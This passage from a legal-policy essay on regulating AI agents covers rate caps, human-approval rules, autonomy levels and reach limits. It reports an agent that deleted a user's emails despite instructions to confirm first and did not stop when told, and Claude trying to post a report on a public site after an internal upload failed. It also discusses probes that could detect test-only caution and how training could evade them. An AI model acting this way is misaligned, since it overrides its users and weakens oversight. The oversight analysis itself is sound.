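In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gave an example of the danger. A faulty program that placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to check orders before they reach an exchange. The systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, individually or "over a short period of time", and orders that look like duplicates. Each broker sets its own thresholds for these checks.

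The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The old program on that server was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that tracked how much had been filled and never retested the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

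Knight had limits, but they did not stop the orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that was not connected to the system sending the orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Ninety-seven automatic emails about the error went out before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them malfunction as well.

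Knight was making almost 1,500 trades a second. The sample rate cap would have allowed 27,100 in 45 minutes, less than 1% of the actual number. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $3 million. But Knight normally handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. A cap of ten orders a second would have ended its ordinary business, while a cap high enough for a busy morning might not have caught the fault. As another control, the SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the server with those entering it. An operator could similarly compare an agent's actions with the tasks people have given it. This could reveal a malfunction at any speed, such as an agent making 4 million payments when someone has asked for 212.

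Letting brokers set their own limits caused a different problem at Merrill Lynch. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Its mistakes disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly lost 99% of their price. Merrill paid $12.5 million and Knight $12 million. The rule may have prevented many other errors that nobody saw, since a blocked order leaves no trace in the market, but these cases show that requiring a limit achieves little if the limit is far too high or not automatic.

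### Limits on price moves

After the flash crash, the exchanges also adopted a system called limit up-limit down, which forbids trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5%, so a share that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95 or above $105. If buyers' bids or sellers' offers stay at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the same 15-second and five-minute periods, which have been in use since 2013.

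The evidence on the limit up-limit down system is mixed. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent, cited staff research that found sudden, short-lived volatility was lower than under an earlier type of circuit breaker. It also noted that more than 90% of the episodes at the edge of a price band ended within five seconds. But *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that exchanges had cancelled no fewer trades than before, and that pauses had become more common in smaller stocks.

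Part of this disagreement comes from different ways of counting cancelled trades. The exchanges, whose assessment the SEC relied on, treated all the cancelled trades in one stock on one day as a single event, while Moise and Flaherty counted every trade. Their data also predate a correction to how the system set its first price of the day. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75% after the correction, so most earlier pauses had probably been unnecessary.

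The safeguard also caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when a fall in Asian markets spread to the United States. More than 1,300 trading halts followed, some within a minute of a share starting or resuming trading, according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade association. The exchanges then changed the rules so that a halted share could resume trading only after an auction on its main exchange. They ran the system as a pilot for six years before it became permanent, and they still publish regular reports on it. Nasdaq was proposing another amendment in May 2026, according to an SEC notice. A badly chosen limit, such as "10 actions a second", would be much harder to correct if a legislature had written it into a statute.

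### Limits on unexecuted orders

The European Union tried to discourage traders from flooding exchanges with orders they soon cancel. Its 2014 law on financial markets required trading venues to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. ESMA's *RTS 9* (2015), a draft of detailed standards from the EU's markets regulator, sets out the basic calculation, which divides a member's orders by its trades and subtracts one. A firm that sends 10,000 orders and makes 100 trades has a ratio of 99, and it breaks the rule if the venue's maximum is lower.

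Traders responded to earlier limits of this kind. In 2012 the Oslo exchange began charging traders who sent more than 70 orders for each trade. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders then sent fewer orders per trade, but trading costs and volatility barely changed. Friederich and Payne found that a similar charge in Milan made it harder to trade large amounts without moving the price.

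A ratio also misses some dangerous behaviour. Knight's faulty server would have scored well because so many of its orders became trades. An agent that made thousands of unwanted payments would also score well, since all of them would go through.

### What AI agents lack

Financial regulators have advantages that a regulator of AI agents would lack. Every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, which records the time, the price and the accounts on both sides, so Kirilenko and colleagues could study every account in the market. Only registered members can connect to a stock exchange directly. Shares and contracts are standard units, and exchanges can cancel obvious mistakes afterwards. AI agents send emails, book hotels, change databases and pay bills through thousands of unconnected services. None of these services has a record of everything an agent does, and nobody can cancel an email that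 people have already read.

Banks and large email providers could enforce limits on their own services. A bank already knows its customers and records their payments. But if an agent makes nine payments through a bank and sends nine emails through another company every second, each company sees a rate below the cap, although the total is 18 actions a second. Enforcing the sample rule would require the two companies to share records or the operator to keep an accurate total.

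The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set duties by size, but they do not cap an agent's actions per second or its spending. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly limit each customer's requests per minute, partly to share out computing power. These limits apply to requests to the model, not to outside actions. An agent may make 50 requests before it takes any outside action, and then a single command can send an email to 10,000 people.

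### Whether a cap on quantity is a cap on speech

The strongest precedent against the rate cap is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had barred individuals and groups from spending more than $1,000 a year on messages for or against a particular candidate for federal office. The Supreme Court struck down the limit because a cap on spending "necessarily reduces the quantity of expression". The Court compared the limit to telling people they may drive as far as they like on a single tank of petrol.

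Defenders of the law had cited *Kovacs*, the sound-truck case, to argue that a government may limit the amount of money spent just as it limits noise. The Court replied that Trenton had restricted how people used loudspeakers, not how much they used them. It also refused to apply the *O'Brien* test, because spending money on a message is not like burning a draft card. A challenger could therefore argue that even a cap on messages that favours no topic deserves stricter review than a noise limit.

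*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) would help the challenger too. Federal law limited how much a person could give to each candidate and to all candidates combined. The Court struck down the combined limit because it stopped donors from supporting as many candidates as they wanted, even when each gift was lawful. The rate cap similarly limits the total number of messages, even when each message would be lawful.

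The government would first reply that most of an agent's actions are not expression. Paying a supplier, booking a room or deleting a duplicate file communicates nothing to anyone, and under *Corley* a command that only software reads is not speech. *Buckley* concerned money that people spent to communicate. This reply works for those actions, but not for a mailing to voters. Under *Chiles*, a court must look at what the law does in the case before it, so the court could uphold the cap for payments and block it for political messages.

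To defend a rate cap on messages, the government could argue that the *Buckley* limit applied only to speech about candidates, while the cap would apply to messages on any subject. It could also argue that the purpose of the cap would be to contain faulty software, whereas the defenders of the *Buckley* limit wanted to equalise people's influence on elections, an aim the Court called foreign to the First Amendment. Both differences make intermediate scrutiny more likely.

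The cap can limit the quantity of speech when messages have a deadline. Suppose a campaign wants its agent to write to 5 million voters in the last two days before an election. The cap allows 1,728,100 messages in that time, so almost two-thirds of the voters would not get its message before they voted. The government could also argue that the cap only delays messages, which is true of the charity director's 5,000 emails about the dam, but *Buckley* is hard to avoid in the campaign's case.

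The campaign might instead use ordinary bulk-mail software, which the cap does not cover because it is not an AI agent. The government could cite this as another way to reach the voters, but the campaign would then ask why it is too dangerous for an agent to send a mailing in an hour if a simpler program may do so. The government would need evidence that agents are more likely than ordinary software to write to people by mistake, or that their mistakes are harder to stop.

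### A trading agent and a publishing agent

If a firm claimed that the rate cap violated its free speech by slowing its trading agent, it would almost certainly lose. Only the exchange's software reads the agent's orders, so a court would apply rational-basis review, and the losses at Knight Capital would be enough to justify the cap.

The cap would still be a poor rule for trading. Some firms continuously offer to buy and sell shares and must update their prices whenever the market moves. If such a firm deals in 1,000 stocks and can send ten orders a second, it can update each price only once every 100 seconds. Faster traders would take advantage of its outdated prices, so it would offer customers worse prices or stop trading. Yet the cap would allow 700 orders in the first minute, which would be worth $140 million if each were for 10,000 shares at $20. A limit on money at risk, like the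 one in the market access rule, fits this harm better. Legislators could exempt orders covered by that rule from the cap without creating a content problem, because the orders are not speech.

The cap's effect on a publishing agent would depend on how the agent publishes. If it posts articles on a website and each article counts as one action, it could post about 864,000 a day. That limit would burden almost no legitimate publisher, but it would do nothing to stop an agent from filling the web with junk. If the agent instead emails one article to 2 million people, the cap would spread the mailing over more than two days. A publisher with a popular website could therefore get the same text to readers much faster than one that has to email them.

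An exemption for messages that people have signed up for would cover the newsletter but not the campaign writing to 5 million voters. Legislators could also let a sender lift the cap for one mailing after checking its text and recipient list. The campaign could then reach every voter before the election. An agent that began writing to strangers on its own would still be limited to ten messages a second. No official would decide whose mailing deserved to go faster, so the rule would avoid the fault the Supreme Court found in Lockport's loudspeaker permits.

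## Limits on autonomy

The approval rule requires a person to look at what an agent is doing, whereas a rate cap only slows the agent down. A person has to agree before the agent makes a payment above $10,000 or deletes another party's data. The rule limits only what the agent may do without asking and doesn't change its abilities.

### Capability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. An accountant who knows how to send a $50,000 payment may still need a manager's signature. Similarly, a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let an agent that can only use a calculator run all day unattended.

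A limit on what an agent may do is reliable only if something outside the model enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If her email provider had required her to enter a code before deleting anything, she would have kept her messages even though the agent ignored her.

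### Five levels and a certificate

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Applied to the agent that pays a firm's suppliers, they would look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the paying agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user decides what to pay and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the invoices, and the user can take over at any time |
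| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and makes the payments but asks the user for advice, such as which suppliers matter most |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it operates at, say, level 4 of the paper's five levels of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before certifying the agent. The certificate would cover only the model, prompts, tools and setting that the body had tested, so a developer that gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

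In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If it fails, a person on standby approves or rejects its steps, then offers advice, and becomes more involved until the agent passes. The level therefore depends on the agent's ability, because a more capable agent needs less help. An agent that scores 70% alone is at level 5 if the pass mark is 60%, but at a lower level if the pass mark is 80%. An error-prone agent that never consults anyone could get a low level because it fails without help, even if its users leave it unattended.

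A developer that wanted a low autonomy level could submit a version that performs badly without help, or one that stops often but lets customers switch the stops off. Feng and colleagues report no trials of the test, and other researchers have found the levels hard to apply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products on the market, places OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4. That rating would leave it unclear whether a law that applied from level 4 upwards covered the product. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the levels in a pilot of their survey of programmers but dropped them because participants found the descriptions slow and difficult to interpret.

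Two agents at different levels of autonomy may also be about equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues give the example of one agent that can earn money by itself and another that needs one click from its user to do so.

### Levels that a company sets for itself

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme they developed at ExxonMobil. It rates each system from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets the highest "allowed autonomy level" the system could have. Reviewers then assess the risk at that level and, if necessary, lower the level until the risk is acceptable.

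One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work towards a goal without step-by-step supervision (C4), but the company requires a person to supervise it and approve consequential repairs (A3), because a bad repair can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

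With separate ratings, the company can tighten or relax an agent's permissions without reassessing its abilities. But two examples don't show that the scheme prevents accidents, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers' judgments vary to future work. A company that assesses its own risks can also call them acceptable when it is in a hurry. The definition of A3 makes this easier because it requires only one of human approval, reversible actions or some means of limiting the damage, so a firm could claim that level for an agent that never seeks approval. A law that borrowed the scheme would need an outside assessor and a stricter definition of A3.

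### Measuring agency inside the model

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency as a property of the model itself. They divide it into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how readily it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. For each part, they would train a probe, a simple statistical tool used to detect a pattern in a running model's internal numbers. A controller would then adjust those numbers until the probe gave the desired score between -1 and 1. Regulators could set a hard cap on the scores for every agent and lower caps for sensitive uses.

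This approach could catch a model that behaves cautiously only when tested, because the probe doesn't rely on what the model writes. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. But Boddy and Joseph ran no experiments on agency and say their proposal needs testing.

A developer could also manipulate the scores by training the model to keep the probe's reading low, and an operator could make up for an agent's lack of persistence with a short program that restarts it whenever it stops early. Before a legislature could defend a ceiling of 0.4, somebody would have to show that agents scoring above it do more harm than those below it.

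### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. The article does not require anyone to approve each action.

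Many agents fall outside this duty. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act, while one that pays suppliers usually isn't. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also finds that the Act requires little of the companies that use these systems. They must put competent people in charge, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But on the paper's reading, the Act does not clearly require them to set up the oversight measures the provider designed.

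The duty assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing and stop it in time. An agent that takes ten actions a second takes 600 while its supervisor spends a minute reading the log. Stopping the agent does not recall emails it has already sent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that someone must specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent keeps meeting new situations. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may also know too little about the model to explain the agent's behaviour to an overseer.

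### How people supervise agents

Most agents still work alone for only short periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median run of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or its user interrupted it. By January 2026, though, the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn.

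*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people who used OpenAI's agent Codex had at least three agents running at once at some point each week. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users among OpenAI's own staff regularly got more than 60 hours of agent work a day. To watch all of it, each of them would have to monitor an average of more than two and a half agents around the clock.

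Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users were watching and stepping in when necessary, and argued that a legal duty to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

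Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The survey by Wu and colleagues partly supports the conclusion. Of 203 programmers, 57% said they watched their agents and stepped in when needed, but only 20% kept or audited a log of what the agents did. Watching also does little to prevent a payment that goes through before anyone can react.

### The arithmetic of approval

An agent fleet that runs at the sample rate cap takes ten actions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If 1% of them need approval, reviewers get 360 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can handle 60 an hour, so the operator needs six reviewers at a time. The operator needs 18 people working eight-hour shifts to run day and night.

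Six reviewers are the bare minimum. Requests arrive unevenly, and if all six must work every minute just to keep up, they can never clear a backlog. With eight reviewers, each would be busy 75% of the time.

The 1% figure is close to what Anthropic found when it had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would mean 288 requests an hour. But nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible. If half of an agent's actions were emails to customers, the operator would get 18,000 requests an hour and need 300 reviewers.

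An operator can avoid this expense by hurrying its reviewers. At ten seconds a request, one person can handle all 360. The operator would still have a record showing that a human approved everything.

### Approval fatigue

People who see too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and to approve many by reflex.

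Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 testers without telling them what it was measuring. It slipped one clearly dangerous command into each person's approval requests, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped only six more.

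Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with the checker, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Other researchers found that human reviewers did poorly, but did not find that automation was clearly better. Yan had people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. Those asked to approve each action separately let through 40% of the unrequested ones. An automated reviewer let through about 46%. A third group could set standing rules in advance but mostly chose to be asked each time, and 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

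Warning people about the dangers of agents may not make them check agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of programmers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. Those who knew of a problem were still more likely to do so after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

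Approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched approvals off or let everything through. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the request gave too little information, such as a script's name but not what the script would do. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because they noticed a danger.

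A regulator should therefore not accept a log of approvals as proof of oversight. It could require operators to insert harmless test requests, as Anthropic did, and report how many their reviewers catch.

### Approving only what cannot be undone

An operator can reserve its reviewers' attention for irreversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, recommends that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action. Current systems tend to treat all actions of one type as equally risky.

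Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file can be undone if there is a backup. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken transfer until the recipient withdraws the money. A law could list irreversible actions, which would be simple to enforce but often wrong. It could instead let operators decide case by case, but that would tempt them to call everything reversible.

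A rule that covers only irreversible actions would encourage operators to make more actions reversible. They could keep deleted files for 30 days or delay emails by ten minutes, and would then need fewer reviewers. But the rule would miss some harmful actions. When an agent reads a confidential file, it changes nothing, yet the user cannot undo the reading, and the agent may later reveal what it learned.

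### Testing the approval rule

The approval rule would interrupt most firms only occasionally. If a firm makes 30 payments above $10,000 a month, a manager who spends five minutes on each would need two and a half hours a month. A court would easily uphold the rule for payments to suppliers because they aren't speech.

As written, the rule is easy to evade, because an agent could pay a $54,000 bill in six instalments of $9,000. Federal law already makes it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file on deposits above $10,000. Legislators could similarly apply the rule to an agent's total payments to the same recipient over a week. An agent could still make 10,000 mistaken payments of $500 to different recipients, or $5 million in total, without asking anyone, so legislators would also need a rate cap or a spending limit.

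The rule must also specify what a person approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which users approve a single action, a whole plan, the use of a particular tool, or a step outside a protected workspace. If approving a tool were enough, a manager could click once to allow payments and never see another request. Legislators could instead require the manager to see every recipient and amount, but allow a list of payments to be approved together.

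The rule on deletions needs more work. A cloud storage company deletes huge numbers of files because customers ask it to or close their accounts. The customer's request should count as human approval, since the data belong to her. For other deletions, the company could move files to a holding area and get a person's approval only before erasing them permanently. Similarly, a social media company whose agent removes thousands of posts an hour could hide them without waiting for approval, as long as the rule did not treat hiding a post as deleting it.

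### Approval before publishing

A legislature could go further and require a person to approve anything an agent publishes. This rule does not mention content, but it applies only when an agent communicates with people. By contrast, the law against destroying draft cards applied whether or not the person meant to express anything. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. It did so without First Amendment review because the law was aimed at conduct that expressed nothing, and it distinguished laws that single out people engaged in expression. A publishing rule does single them out, so the government could not call the burden on expression a side effect of regulating something else.

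The burden would be trivial for some speakers. The charity director who wrote a letter about the dam has already read it and can approve it in seconds. But suppose a news site's agent translates 500 articles a day into ten languages. If a person needs five minutes to check each of the 5,000 translations, the site would need about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. It would probably drop some languages instead. The Supreme Court worried about a similar loss in *Smith v. California*, the case about the bookseller and the obscene book.

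How much that loss matters legally depends on whether AI outputs count as speech. Austin and Levy would see little problem, because nobody at the site has read the translations. Salib would give some weight to the readers who lose access to the translations, and Barthold would treat the loss as a burden on fully protected speech.

The site could also argue that the rule is a prior restraint, because the site cannot publish until someone approves. That argument is weaker than it was against Lockport's loudspeaker permits, because the site chooses who approves and no official can refuse. It would be stronger if inspectors could demand records showing who approved an anonymous post, since the Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

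A court would probably treat the rule as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, unless its sponsors had said they wanted to stop AI from misleading voters. The sponsors would do better to cite agents that publish by accident. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the company's automated checker stopped it. Preventing such mistakes protects people's choice about whether to speak, regardless of the subject.

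Even with that justification, the rule would probably fail. It would delay every translation and weather report to prevent occasional leaks, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that reviewers would miss many of those leaks. In *McCullen*, the Supreme Court faulted Massachusetts for not seriously trying measures that burdened less speech. The legislature would also have to define publishing. If the definition included a chatbot's private answers, a service that gives a million answers a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers at one minute per answer. If the definition were unclear, the rule could also be challenged for vagueness.

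A narrower rule would require approval only before an agent publishes somewhere for the first time. The news site would approve its own pages once, and its agent could then post translations there without delay. Claude would have had to ask before posting the report on the public site. This rule would not stop an agent from posting the wrong text in an approved place, but the state could defend it much more easily because it would rarely delay anything that people meant to publish.

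## Limits on reach

Requiring human approval doesn't prevent misuse when the person approving is a hacker, so legislators who worry about this may want to limit a system's reach. Reach includes who may use a model, which other systems it may access, such as a hospital's records or a power company's controls, and how widely its outputs spread, for example through social media feeds. The launch cap restricts who may use a new model by limiting it to a million users for 30 days.

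### Which systems an agent may touch

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for people who do it through an AI agent. In June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise such cases. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

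The Supreme Court has read part of the Act in a way that would suit a content-neutral rule. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that, despite his corrupt motive, he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A limit on agents could work the same way. If a statute barred agents from connecting to a power station's controls without the owner's permission, officials would only have to find out whether an agent had connected and whether the owner had agreed.

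Such a rule would rarely burden speech, since under *Corley* a command that only software reads isn't speech. But restricting what agents may read could burden the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont*. Suppose a reporter has an agent search the minutes of 400 town councils every night for votes on land sales. A law that kept agents off public websites would deny her information that anyone may read, and she could invoke that right. A state could avoid most of that argument by restricting agents only on systems that their owners have closed to the public.

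### How widely outputs spread

Platforms amplify some posts by recommending them or ranking them higher. Some legislators would regulate that choice rather than the posts themselves. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* that this approach rarely avoids First Amendment limits. She agrees with a colleague that free speech is not the same as free reach when the decision is made by private companies, which don't owe anyone an audience. But the government may not restrict either speech or its reach, with narrow exceptions.

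Her main authority is *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable operators limit access to sexual programmes. The Court held that content-based burdens on speech must pass the same test as content-based bans. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later applied similar reasoning to the internet, holding that election officials could not restrict a web page's title more tightly than its text, since the text is useless if nobody reaches it.

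Keller also expects platforms to be too cautious, as the Supreme Court expected the bookseller to be in *Smith v. California*. A platform that has to pay damages for amplifying a libel will demote posts that merely look risky, so fewer people will see lawful speech.

The *Playboy* rule concerns burdens that depend on content, so Keller looks for burdens that don't. She considers a ban on all amplification extreme because it would stop platforms from recommending anything. It is also unclear what an unamplified feed would look like. For example, if 50 of a user's friends share the same post, it could appear once or 50 times. Keller is more hopeful about a "circuit breaker", which would limit how often a platform may show any item or how fast the item's audience may grow. She compares this to the old limits on loudspeakers.

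A circuit breaker would still affect some speakers more than others. Suppose a rule barred platforms from letting a post's audience more than double each hour. A newspaper's post that starts with 100,000 viewers could reach a million in under three and a half hours, while a bystander's video that starts with 1,000 would need about ten hours. Keller points out that such a rule would have slowed the spread of the video of George Floyd's death. Under *Ward*, an uneven effect doesn't make a rule content-based, but a court would consider the delay to important news when deciding whether the rule burdened too much speech.

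Keller thinks privacy and competition law are the most promising routes. A privacy law could let users decide which of their clicks a platform may use to choose posts for them, and competition law could give them more ranking services to choose from. These laws wouldn't tell a platform what to show, but they also wouldn't do much about a flood of AI-made videos that people enjoy, since users could keep asking for them.

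### A voluntary review

The biggest recent dispute over reach was about who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and on 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409. The order required the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret tests of hacking ability. Coverage therefore depended on capability, but an evaluator can apply that criterion without judging anyone's message.

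The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they would choose with the government. The 30 days cover only the period before the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. The order said that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

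Ten days after the president signed it, the government used export law to require a licence for two models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, its newest public model, and the more capable Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

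Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser. A partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but the company refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

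Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company saw a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass. Officials had given it only spoken evidence. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities, although Anthropic conceded that somebody probably would. It did not think a narrow bypass justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

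Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, and the evidence that would resolve the dispute isn't public. They may also have been describing different things, since Sacks spoke about what the bypass could make possible, while Anthropic described what the demonstration had produced. The government would have needed to show in court that the danger was real, and probably also to explain why it hadn't acted against other models that could find the same flaws.

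The department eased the order on 26 June, but Fable remained unavailable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* explains that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Customers began regaining access to Fable on 1 July.

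The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review was now voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

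The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

### Whether remote access is an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company may need a licence to send certain technology abroad. The Commerce Department's "deemed export" rule treats releasing such technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public notice or comment. According to Rozenshtein, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls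 to restrict access to an AI model.

Fable's customers, in the United States and abroad, sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers back, but they never received the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't an export. The department explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

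The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation to copy part of the technology from Fable's answers. The essay's counterargument is that an engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

The letter is also broader than the regulation it cites, which concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter barred every foreigner who wasn't a lawful resident, including Canadian tourists.

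Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible. He too doubted that remote use counts as an export, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. But he saw two firmer grounds:

- The weights are plainly technology, so the department could keep Anthropic's foreign employees away from them. He warned that this might exclude the researchers who were needed to fix the problem.
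- Export rules define technology to include information that is necessary to develop or use controlled items. That might cover an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack.

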